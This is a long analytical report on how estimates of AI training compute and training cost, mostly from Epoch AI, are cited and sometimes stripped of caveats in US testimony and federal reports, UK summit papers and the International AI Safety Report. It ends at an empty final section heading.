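On 4 December 2026, Anthropic provided a rare check on outside estimates of its training compute. Its chief science officer and co-founder, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold also used in US legislation. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that fellow co-founder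 Sam McCandlish disclosed the same thing that day.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification from McCandlish that Anthropic's figure includes stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. This contradicts one possible explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining.

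Kaplan gave no totals for individual models. "Under 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 10^25, and "most" allows exceptions, which may well be Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong thread, thought the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26.

Nesov had also made one of these public estimates, putting the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is at least three times too high for any of those models that fall under Anthropic's ceiling. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate of the computing capacity used for the training, from about 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov also now guesses that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Epoch AI had to make the same kind of assumption for ImageGPT.

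The accuracy of Epoch AI's own estimates is harder to judge, because Kaplan didn't say whose estimates were too high and Epoch AI lacks estimates for nearly all leading models from the past year. A threefold error on one model would not discredit Epoch AI's confidence grades, since even an estimate graded Confident allows for an error that large. A run of errors in the same direction would be more serious, because if the intervals are sound and the errors independent, the estimates should be too low about as often as too high.

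There are good reasons to expect training-compute estimates to be too high. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and estimates based on benchmark scores come out too high when this happens. A developer's total computing resources can also mislead. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, but much of that can go to experiments and to running models for customers.

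The disclosure also suggests that readers who take "frontier" on a compute chart to mean "most capable" could now be badly wrong. Extending growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 to June 2026 gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, at least twelve times what most of the year's Claude models used. Some Claude models advanced the frontier of capability with far less compute than the trend line would suggest. This doesn't refute the trend, which describes the largest training runs, and other developers or Anthropic's own biggest models may still be on it.

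Epoch AI's publications list showed no reply as of 4 December, the day of Kaplan's post, but that is too early to conclude anything from the absence. Three days later Ritchie and two colleagues at Our World in Data called on AI companies to publish the training compute of each model. Ritchie argued that companies already know the numbers, because they need them for regulatory reporting, and could release them the same day.

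## Compute charts in US congressional testimony and federal reports

Epoch AI's compute data has appeared in a footnote to a witness's congressional testimony, a Congressional Budget Office report, a Federal Reserve staff note and a White House report on AI and economic growth. The numbers in the testimony, the staff note and the White House report mostly match Epoch AI's, but the writers were less careful about what the numbers cover. The worst example is a claim about the US share of the world's AI computing power, which appears in both the Federal Reserve note and the White House report.

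### A footnote about DeepSeek

On 8 April 2025, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models had alarmed US policymakers that winter. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, testified.

Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, disagreed with some commentators who had called DeepSeek's rise a "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek's V3 model roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. V3 probably cost less to train, but training costs fall quickly across the industry.

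In a footnote, Fist put the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an estimated 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP, citing the version of Epoch AI's database from four days before the hearing. Fist calculated that training Claude on the H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek had, would take around 20,000 chips running for three months, while V3 took around 2,000 for the same time. The calculation implies that each chip would run at a little under a quarter of its peak speed, which is at the low end of the usual range.

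Fist's footnote reproduces the number well. Fist kept the word "estimated" and dated the source, so anyone with an archived copy of the database can check the number. The footnote gives no uncertainty interval, though, and Fist's conclusion depends on that interval.

Fist wrote that reaching a given level of performance gets about 4 times cheaper each year, so V3 "wasn't too far off the overall cost-efficiency trend". At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of about 2.5 in eight months. Fist's chip counts differ by a factor of 10, which is equivalent to about 20 months of progress at that rate.

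Even if the Claude estimate had Epoch AI's best confidence grade, its 90% interval would run from about 1.2 to 11 × 10^25 FLOP. At the low end, V3 would have used about a third as much compute as Claude, which is close to the trend. At the high end, it would have used a thirtieth, which would look like a real break from the past. Fist was right that falling costs are normal, and called V3 "impressively efficient", but the estimate is too rough to show how far V3 was from the trend.

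This mattered because Fist went on to defend US export controls on advanced chips. If a Chinese company had suddenly found a way to match American models with a tenth of the compute, restricting its supply of chips would look less useful.

Fist also told the subcommittee that, based on "near-term trends", training frontier models would soon require several gigawatts of power. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

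Witnesses can make an argument about compute without a training-compute chart. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, Feith (2026), a former US official, argued that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale and supported the point by comparing chips. Feith wrote that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. For Huawei's output, Feith used estimates from the Institute for Progress, Fist's organisation. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese labs copy American models partly to make up for "their deficit in compute", but did not quantify the deficit in that testimony. Chips are the natural unit in these debates because export controls restrict chip sales, not the size of training runs.

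### Can training keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines what could stop training compute from continuing to grow about fourfold a year. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

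Epoch AI examined four possible limits and calculated the largest training run that each would allow. The table has two rows for power because a developer could train a model at one site or across several.

| Limit | Epoch AI's range for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
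| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays in each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is a limit because larger models need more operations in sequence. Extra chips can process more data at once, but past a certain point they don't shorten the sequence.

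The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP falls inside most of these ranges. If power, chips or data were at the low end of their ranges, a training run of that size would be impossible. The lowest estimate for training across several sites is 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is a tenth of the headline figure but still 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

Epoch AI expects power to run short first. It estimated that US data center capacity could grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of that for a single training run, or about 8 gigawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, after allowing for more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training times.

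The 80% is debatable. *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, a later Epoch AI study, describes AI's power use as divided about equally among training, experiments and running models for users. If the leading company could use only a third of its power for training, the calculation would give 3.3 gigawatts, well short of the 6 required. But a company can postpone other work when it starts a large run, so training could take a much larger share than average for a few months.

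The main condition is money, since Epoch AI wrote that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The study did not thoroughly analyze whether they would. Its finding therefore concerns what is feasible and doesn't predict that anyone will train such a model. Developers can also make progress without record-breaking runs. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

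Epoch AI's own summary, in its review of 2024, says the trend "can continue until 2030" under fairly conservative assumptions, leading to a 10,000-fold increase. It doesn't mention that this depends on spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so an official who worked from the summary could leave out that condition without knowing about it.

### The Congressional Budget Office report

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan economic and budget analysis, published its first report on AI on 20 December 2024. Epoch AI lists the report among those that discuss the scaling study.

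The study was probably only background for the Congressional Budget Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (2024). According to its abstract, the report gives an overview of how AI could affect growth, jobs, wages and the budget, and the direction, size and timing of the budget effects are uncertain. The House Budget Committee (2024), which commissioned the report, described the analysis as qualitative. A qualitative report has no revenue or spending forecast that would change if the largest training run in 2030 were ten times smaller.

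The committee's announcement quotes CBO on the steam engine, low-skilled workers, tax audits and Medicare fraud. Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions training compute, so the people who ordered the report don't seem to have considered the scaling study one of its main points.

Epoch AI also says that the study "is already helping governments plan for the infrastructure needed for AI development". That would be much stronger influence than a mention by CBO, but Epoch AI names no government or plan.

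### The Federal Reserve note

On 6 October 2025 the Federal Reserve published a staff note comparing AI in the United States with AI in China and other advanced economies. Notes in this series give the views of staff members, not those of the central bank.

Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, called compute the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI. According to the note, the United States controls "an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute", China 14% and the EU 4.8%. The figures come from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, the large groups of AI chips that companies and governments use to train and run models. These percentages measure computing capacity in each country, not the compute used in any training run.

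According to the notes under Haag's chart, the data cover an estimated 10–20% of global capacity. The 74% figure is therefore the US share of the clusters that Epoch AI found, but in the main text Haag presents it as the US share of clusters worldwide.

The difference could be large. If the United States had 60% of the capacity missing from the database, its true share would be about 61–63%, depending on how much is missing. In *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, Epoch AI assumes that the United States "maintains a 50% share of worldwide AI capacity". That assumption concerns the power capacity of data centers rather than the performance of chips, so it and the Federal Reserve note's figure could both be right. But someone who read only the note would not learn that Epoch AI also uses a much lower figure.

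The 74% figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because Epoch AI's database may miss more Chinese clusters than American ones. In an appendix, Haag warned that figures for China's high-end compute are unreliable and that widespread chip smuggling may lead to underestimates.

Haag's other measures all put the United States ahead of China, but by very different margins. The lead is about 5 to 1 in Epoch AI's data, compared with more than 10 to 1 in the number of data centers, about 3 to 1 in an index of cloud capacity and 1.6 to 1 in installed servers. Haag's conclusion that American strengths "remain durable" also draws on investment and research spending, so it would still hold without the 74% figure.

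The note cites AI Index figures showing that private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 totaled more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the EU. Haag cautioned that private investment is a poor measure for China, where local government funds have put roughly $184 billion into AI-related firms.

### The White House report

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a report that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and argues that the United States leads on most measures. Nine of its 14 charts credit Epoch AI or the AI Index.

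| Chart | Credit | Axis and dates | Notes under the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI | Logarithmic, 2012–2026 | Define FLOP but don't mention estimates |
| Cloud cost of training | Epoch AI | Logarithmic, 2016–2025 | Call the costs estimates, for final training runs only |
| AI companies' revenue | Epoch AI and news outlets | Ordinary, 2023–2024 | Identify Google DeepMind's figures as estimates |
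| OpenAI's past revenue | Epoch AI | Ordinary, by years since $1 billion | None |
| OpenAI's projected revenue | Epoch AI | Ordinary, by years since $10 billion | None, but the label reads "projected" |
| Private investment by country | Quid and the AI Index | Ordinary, 2024 | None |
| Large-scale AI systems by country | Epoch AI and Our World in Data | Ordinary, 2019–2025 | Give the cutoff of 10^23 FLOP |
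| GPU clusters by country | Epoch AI | Percentage, 2019–2025 | Give the coverage of 10–20% |
| Chinese models by hardware | Institute for Progress and Epoch AI | Ordinary, 2014–2025 | Define a Chinese model |

Chart notes often include caveats that the text omits. The council wrote that the United States has about 74% of "the world's compute capacity for AI", and cited Epoch AI directly. The accompanying chart includes the warning about coverage, as Haag's does, but anyone who quotes only the sentence will leave it out. The council also dropped Haag's qualifiers "estimated" and "high-end".

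The council made a similar mistake with the count of large AI systems. It credited the United States with 154 systems "of size about equal to GPT-3". The note under the chart correctly describes them as systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which is a minimum and not a typical size. Grok 4 also exceeds that minimum, and it was trained with more than 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Fourfold a year and a billion-fold since 2012

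The council wrote that the computing power used to train "an AI model" has grown about 4-fold a year since 2010. This matches the estimate for all notable models in the 2024 Epoch AI article cited in its footnote, which is 4.1 times a year since 2010. The 4-5x in the article's title is for frontier models.

The council reported the rate and the start date accurately, but it left out the interval of 3.7 to 4.6 and the word "notable". Omitting "notable" is more serious because Epoch AI's trend provides little information about the thousands of smaller models that companies and universities train.

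The council also wrote that training compute has risen more than a billion-fold since 2012. Over 13 years, that would take growth of nearly 5 times a year; growth of 4 times a year would give only about a 67 million-fold rise. The council doesn't explain the difference, but the larger number probably compares the biggest models at each end of the chart, while the fourfold rate describes notable models as a group.

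The chart's compute axis runs from 10^17 to 10^27 FLOP. The axis title doesn't identify the scale as logarithmic, although the council labeled the scale on its cost chart. The chart includes GPT-4 and Grok 4 among its named examples. The council presented their compute figures as facts, but Epoch AI had to estimate both, and the GPT-4 estimate has the lowest confidence grade.

The council cautioned that the link between compute and performance is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and "could someday end". It also attributed the revenue projection to OpenAI and noted that some people doubt it.

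### Two figures for the same investment

The council gave US private AI investment in 2024 as $94 billion in one chart and $109 billion in another. Both charts credit the data firm Quid. The chart with the lower figure uses data obtained through Our World in Data and also credits the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes US inflation data. The lower figure is therefore probably in an earlier year's dollars, although the axis is labeled only "Billions (USD)".

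For investment since 2013, the council repeated Haag's figures of $470 billion and $50 billion, citing the Federal Reserve. Haag had taken them from the AI Index, but the council's footnote doesn't show that, so a reader could easily count the Federal Reserve and the AI Index as two sources that agree.

The council's figures on the use of AI need a similar warning. It reported the AI Index's finding that 78% of organizations used AI in 2024, and then a Census Bureau figure of about 10% of firms in September 2025, without saying why the two differ. Haag had explained that such figures differ because private surveys include too many large firms in AI-intensive industries, while national statistics are meant to represent small firms too.

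### What the charts did for the council's argument

The charts support the council's argument that the United States is ahead and that the administration's policies will keep it there. The report can't have led to those policies, because they came first. In July 2025, President Trump signed the tax law and an order to speed up permits for data centers, and the administration released the AI Action Plan. An order aimed at state AI laws followed in December. Officials may have seen Epoch AI's data earlier, but the council doesn't say so.

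The report could have more effect on what officials monitor from now on. The council compared its AI measures to housing starts, which analysts watch for early signs of the economy's direction, and argued that AI's uncertain effects need constant monitoring. It listed growth in training compute among the signs of investment and referred readers to Epoch AI's work on what AI will look like in 2030 for other indicators.

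## Compute charts in UK documents and the International AI Safety Report

On 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published compute figures in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the abilities and risks of the most capable models. Governments still had to decide at the summit what to do, whereas the White House report came out after the administration had settled its policies. The UK government (2023) presented the paper as material for the summit discussions, not as government policy.

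### The 55 million figure in the Bletchley paper

According to the Bletchley paper, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million "over the past decade". The government used this growth to argue that AI progress had been rapid and would probably continue for several years, and concluded that the risks needed more research. The figure supports that argument, but nothing in the paper shows that the figure affected what governments agreed at the summit.

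A footnote credits the 2022 paper on compute trends whose success led its authors to found Epoch AI. Heim, a co-author of that paper, summarised it in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2023) and gave the same factor of 55 million, but over 12 years instead of 10.

Growth of 55 million-fold over 12 years is 4.4 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for models since 2010. Without the two missing years, the same growth would require 5.9 times a year. At 4.4 times a year, compute would have grown a little under 3 million-fold in a decade, about a twentieth of the government's figure.

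The government's own footnotes support the smaller number. According to one of them, spending on compute triples each year (growth of 200%), while the cost of a given amount of compute falls by about 30%. Compute therefore grows 4.3-fold a year (3 divided by 0.7), or about 2 million-fold in a decade.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same paper, puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at 10 billion-fold, about 180 times Heim's figure. It also gives a doubling time of five to six months, which would produce growth of between 17 million and 470 million-fold in 12 years. That range includes Heim's 55 million but not the 10 billion. The larger figure probably compares an ordinary model from 2010 with one of the very largest from 2022.

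The government's paper on frontier AI left out a 2022 finding that might have seemed more relevant to its subject. From about 2016, the largest corporate models appeared to follow a separate, slower trend, with compute doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI called the division into eras one of the 2022 paper's more speculative contributions, and its 2024 study found growth of 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models. The government probably did well to omit the slower trend, but its readers wouldn't have known that the experts it cited had recently published a much lower rate for the biggest models.

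They also couldn't see how rough some of the estimates were. When the researchers estimated compute from chips and training time, they often assumed the chips ran at 10% of peak speed. If the real figure was 30%, the estimate was a third of the true value. When a developer didn't name its chips, the researchers often had to guess the chip model from the year of publication.

### The caveats and the GPT chart

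The government cautioned that keeping up the growth in compute and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches, because developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find new sources of high-quality data. It added that better algorithms might reduce the need for compute. Heim was more doubtful that this growth would last, calling a six-month doubling time "probably unsustainable in the future".

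The arithmetic behind the spending caveat is imprecise. A footnote triples a reported $50 million for GPT-4's compute every year for seven years and gets $150 billion, though the correct result is about $109 billion. Either figure supports the point that the trend would become extremely expensive, but neither amounts to "hundreds of billions of pounds".

The paper's training-compute chart, credited to "Epoch", covers only OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023. The few points form a clean line, but they can't show whether other developers followed the same trend. The caption doesn't mention estimates, although OpenAI never disclosed the compute used to train GPT-4, its main model of 2023.

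A footnote to the caption defines the wrong unit, FLOP/S (floating-point operations per second), which measures a computer's speed. The chart shows the total number of operations in a training run. A reader who mistook GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a speed would imagine a machine as powerful as 20 billion H100 chips.

People who use the text description instead of the image get even less information, because it states that the compute used to train GPT models "is increasing exponentially" without giving any values, rate or uncertainty.

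*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a companion paper by the UK government's scientists published the same day, was more cautious about trend lines. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. The scientists expected the next generation of models to use about ten times more compute, but for 2030 they wrote five scenarios rather than extending a compute curve. The scenarios also varied factors such as ownership, access, safety measures and geopolitics.

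The main paper's web page is now headed "Updated 28 April 2025", but the only change the UK government lists for that date is the addition of another annex on scenarios for 2030. The paper still includes the 55 million figure and the GPT chart that ends in 2023, so a reader who trusts the heading could quote both as figures for 2025.

### The interim report of May 2024

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on AI safety, which also included Epoch AI's compute data. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the first two editions in its research series, under Crown copyright. Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed the Bletchley paper, led the writing. The writing group included Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, and Anson Ho joined for the second edition. Besiroglu and Ho had also co-written the 2022 paper.

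The first edition, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months.

Its compute chart covers notable models from many developers. The credit line lists Epoch AI, the title of the original visualisation and the web address, and notes Epoch AI's permission. The caption describes the values as estimates, with an error range of a factor of two for most models and a factor of five for recent undisclosed ones "like GPT-4". Neither the White House's chart nor Tim Fist's footnote on Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an error range.

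The error range soon looked too narrow. Epoch AI's current 90% interval for GPT-4 extends a factor of 31 above and below the estimate.

The two ranges don't strictly contradict each other, because Bengio's team didn't say how likely the true value was to fall within a factor of five of the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the newer interval implies about a 56% chance that it does. Most readers would probably expect "accurate within a factor of five" to mean a much higher chance.

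The text also says that training compute increased ten billion-fold between 2010 and 2023. The starting value, about 10^15 FLOP, is an average for notable models, while the end value, 10^25 FLOP, is the compute for a single model, Inflection-2. Like the White House's billion-fold figure, this increase is far larger than growth of 4 times a year would give, because it compares a typical model with one at the top of the chart.

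Bengio's team chose Inflection-2 because it was the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget, so the comparison's endpoint doesn't depend on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4's compute.

Bengio's team added that there was too little data to tell whether the trend had changed during the 2020s. They projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times more compute by the end of 2026 than the most compute-intensive models of 2023. This is equivalent to compute growing by a factor of 3.4 to 4.6 each year for three years.

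### What changed in January 2025

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), keeps the figure of fourfold annual growth but in one place describes it as growth in "compute for pre-training". This correction is useful because a pre-training figure excludes the compute developers use for later stages of training and for running the models.

The projection for the end of 2026 changed from "40x to 100x" to "roughly 100x", the top of the old range, although the annual growth rate stayed the same. Growth of 4 times a year gives a 64-fold increase over three years, or about 180-fold from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026. "Roughly 100x" falls between these figures and is reasonable, but the earlier range better showed the uncertainty in the projection.

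The date for that projection has now arrived. A hundred times the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell whether the projection came true, because almost none of the past year's leading models has a public compute estimate.

The 2025 edition also discusses a 10,000-fold increase in training compute by 2030. That number probably comes from Epoch AI's study of whether scaling can continue until 2030, which gives the same multiple of GPT-4's compute and lists similar bottlenecks. The International AI Safety Report describes growth on this scale as likely feasible, depending on investment and policy decisions, but says the current pace is more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s.

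### From four to five times a year

In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues put compute growth at roughly 5x a year. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the edition describes exponential growth in computing power since 2012.

The increase in the rate from 4 to 5 may reflect a different choice of models rather than an acceleration. The older rate is close to Epoch AI's figure for all notable models, while the newer one matches Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models. Switching from one group to the other can raise the reported rate without any change in what developers are doing.

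Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent" with the trajectories in the previous edition. They cited data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a sign that companies were still committed to scaling.

The new rate still changes projections considerably. Fourfold annual growth from 2023 models gives a 64-fold increase by 2026 and about a 16,000-fold increase by 2030. Fivefold growth gives increases of 125-fold and about 78,000-fold. A government that updates the rate in an old projection should also check which models the new rate describes.

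### What the executive summaries leave out

The interim report and the January 2025 edition both begin with an executive summary that repeats the compute figures with fewer qualifications than the chapters give. Ministers and their advisers are more likely to read a summary than a full report with several hundred references.

| Edition | In the executive summary | Only in the chapters |
|---|---|---|
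| May 2024 | Compute grows about 4× a year | Estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, or five for undisclosed models; too little data to see a change in the 2020s |
| May 2024 | 40 to 100 times more compute by the end of 2026 | Growth beyond 100 to 1,000 times the latest runs may be hard to finance |
| January 2025 | Compute "used for training" grows about 4× a year | The rate applies to pre-training |
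| January 2025 | 10,000 times more compute by 2030 | Today's pace will more likely become infeasible after the 2020s; the returns may not justify the cost |

In both summaries, Bengio's team kept the most important condition, that the increases would happen "if recent trends continue". They also listed data, chips, capital and energy as possible bottlenecks and kept "approximately" in front of the annual rate. Because of these qualifications, an official who copies the sentences in full will not seriously mislead anyone.

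The chapters of the *International AI Safety Report* use numbered references, so a reader can trace the doubling time to a particular study. The January 2025 summary omits these references and attributes the growth rate only to "recent estimates". Anyone who cites the summary will therefore credit the report without mentioning Epoch AI's part in the figure.

Leaving out the error range matters less for the growth rate than for individual models, because random errors of a factor of two or five largely average out in a trend fitted to many models over more than a decade. The errors matter a lot to someone reading a single model's value off the chart, though that person would at least have the caption in front of them. Omitting "pre-training" is harder to excuse because it changes what the number measures, and adding the word would have been easy.

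The January 2025 edition has an even shorter summary, two pages of key findings. Bengio's team gave no growth rate in it, writing that rapid scaling "may remain physically feasible for at least several years". This wording is vaguer than the executive summary's but harder to misquote, and it still distinguishes what developers could do from what they will do.

### How quickly a compute chart ages

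Even an accurately copied compute chart goes out of date quickly. If the compute used at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, frontier compute after m months is g^(m/12) times the last value on the chart. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, an 18-month-old chart understates frontier compute by a factor of 5^1.5, or about 11. The table shows this factor for other ages and for the low and high ends of Epoch AI's current interval for g.

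| Age of the newest data | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2× | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| 12 months | 4× | 5× | 6× |
| 18 months | 8× | 11× | 15× |
| 24 months | 16× | 25× | 36× |

A chart's age should be counted from its newest data rather than from the document's publication date. Bengio's team stopped writing the second edition on 5 December 2024, so its data was at least 14 months old when the third appeared in February 2026. If frontier training compute grew 5 times a year, it would have increased by a factor of 6.5 in those 14 months.

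Growth rates stay current much longer than levels. The international report's figure for annual growth in training compute changed only from 4x to 5x in nearly two years. The interim report gave Inflection-2 as its example of the largest model with a published compute budget, but this was out of date within about two months, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times as much compute.

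The calculation only works if the trend has held, and GPT-4 and Grok 4 offer a rough test. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4. Growth of 5 times a year over that period would give a 43-fold increase, but the estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 25, which matches growth of 4 times a year. The comparison can't show which rate is right because the GPT-4 estimate has a wide enough error range to fit either, but it suggests the elevenfold figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a correction to apply to an old chart.

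The correction would be far too large for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took less than five times the compute estimated for GPT-4. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 125 over three years.

### The Key Updates

In the weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the second edition, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above those of earlier models. Bengio added a chair's note at the front, asking people to keep in mind when reading the risk assessments that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them.

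In October 2025 the team began publishing this kind of late note regularly as the Key Update, a shorter report between the annual editions. They explained the decision in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the annual report came out in January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their implications uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day. The team wanted to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the report's expert input and the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

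The team also wrote in Transformer that people get used to each advance so quickly that it becomes difficult to keep "calibrated views of capability growth rates". This applies to charts too, since someone who last looked at one a year ago may remember its shape but forget how old it is.

More frequent publication should help most with tracking capabilities, because anyone with access to a new model can test it within days. It should help less with compute, because an update can add only the models for which someone has a compute figure, and developers have stopped providing the information outsiders need to estimate one. Updates also don't change existing copies. A ministry that reprinted the January 2025 figures would have to notice the newer publication and replace them itself, and the British government's own Bletchley paper still carries its 2023 chart under a 2025 date.

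## Training-cost figures in testimony, reports and statutes

The 2024 AI Index gives the best-known estimate of GPT-4's training cost, $78 million. Epoch AI has also published figures of $40 million, $90 million and $800 million for the same model. All four could be right because they count different things. An official who quotes one without saying what it covers may compare one developer's rental bill with another's whole budget.

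### From compute to dollars

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. An outsider who has only a compute estimate divides it by the chips' actual speed to get chip-hours, so any error in the estimate carries over into the cost.

Training GPT-4 would have taken about 53 million chip-hours if OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and ran Nvidia A100 chips at a third of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to convert chip-hours into dollars.

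The simplest way to estimate training cost is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud rental price, as the AI Index did. Its $78 million estimate works out to about $1.46 per chip-hour in this example. Cottier and colleagues normally use the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers often negotiate prices well below the list price.

The second method charges the training run only for the value the hardware loses while it is in use, plus electricity:

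amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is roughly the share of its value that a chip loses each year as better ones appear. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, or $30,600 with its share of the server and network. If training began 21 months after the chips became available, that $30,600 would have fallen to about $17,400. The formula then gives $34 million before electricity. Electricity averages 9% of the total, and adding it brings the cost to about $38 million, close to the published $40 million.

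The third method covers the model's whole development. Experiments, failed runs, evaluation and fine-tuning raise the compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Cottier and colleagues then add the pay of researchers and engineers, including company shares. This pay made up 29–49% of the total cost for the four models they studied.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
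|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | $78 million |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, including staff | About $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The figure that includes staff follows from the $90 million, because hardware made up 47–64% of the total for the four models.

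All these estimates are rough. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, the 90% interval for the amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models with known costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from amortised hardware. The final run of BLOOM, an open research model, probably cost about $1.2 million, which was closer to the amortised estimate than to the cloud-price one.

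They still recommend the amortised method for frontier models because the biggest developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. The reason is sensible, but two runs costing a couple of million dollars each are weak evidence about a model that cost at least 20 times as much.

### The AI Index chart and its copies

Stanford HAI originally reported that GPT-4 used "an estimated $78 million worth of compute to train" and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million "for compute". It dropped these qualifiers in its own online summary, writing that GPT-4 "cost $78 million to train" and calling the $191 million Gemini's "price tag". Fortune (2024) stayed closer to the original wording, keeping both "estimated" and "worth of compute".

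The AI Index's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 is less reliable than it looks. On its chart, Gemini Ultra cost almost two and a half times as much as GPT-4. By the amortised method, Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, which is less than GPT-4. Google designs its own chips, and the amortised method uses what they cost Google, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at about $5,000 each. The cloud method uses the price Google charges its customers. Even the top of the amortised estimate's 90% interval, about $150 million, is below the AI Index's figure for Gemini Ultra. If a legislator used the chart to argue that costs had more than doubled between the two models, part of that increase would reflect Google's cloud prices.

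The amortised figures came out in May 2024, a month after the chart. The AI Index funded the study, and three authors listed Stanford as an affiliation. The two publications are therefore successive versions of one project, and the second recommends a different method for frontier models. The methods agree much better on growth, which is 2.4 times a year by the amortised method and 2.5 times by the cloud method. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for the amortised rate, while the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

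Official documents have used the same kind of data with some care. The White House's 2026 report on AI and growth charted Epoch AI's cloud costs and noted that they were estimates for final training runs only. The European Commission doesn't specify a method for its figure of "tens of millions of euros" for a model of 10^25 FLOP, but the figure is broad enough to fit either of the GPT-4 figures, which give $20 million or $39 million when halved.

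### What training costs now

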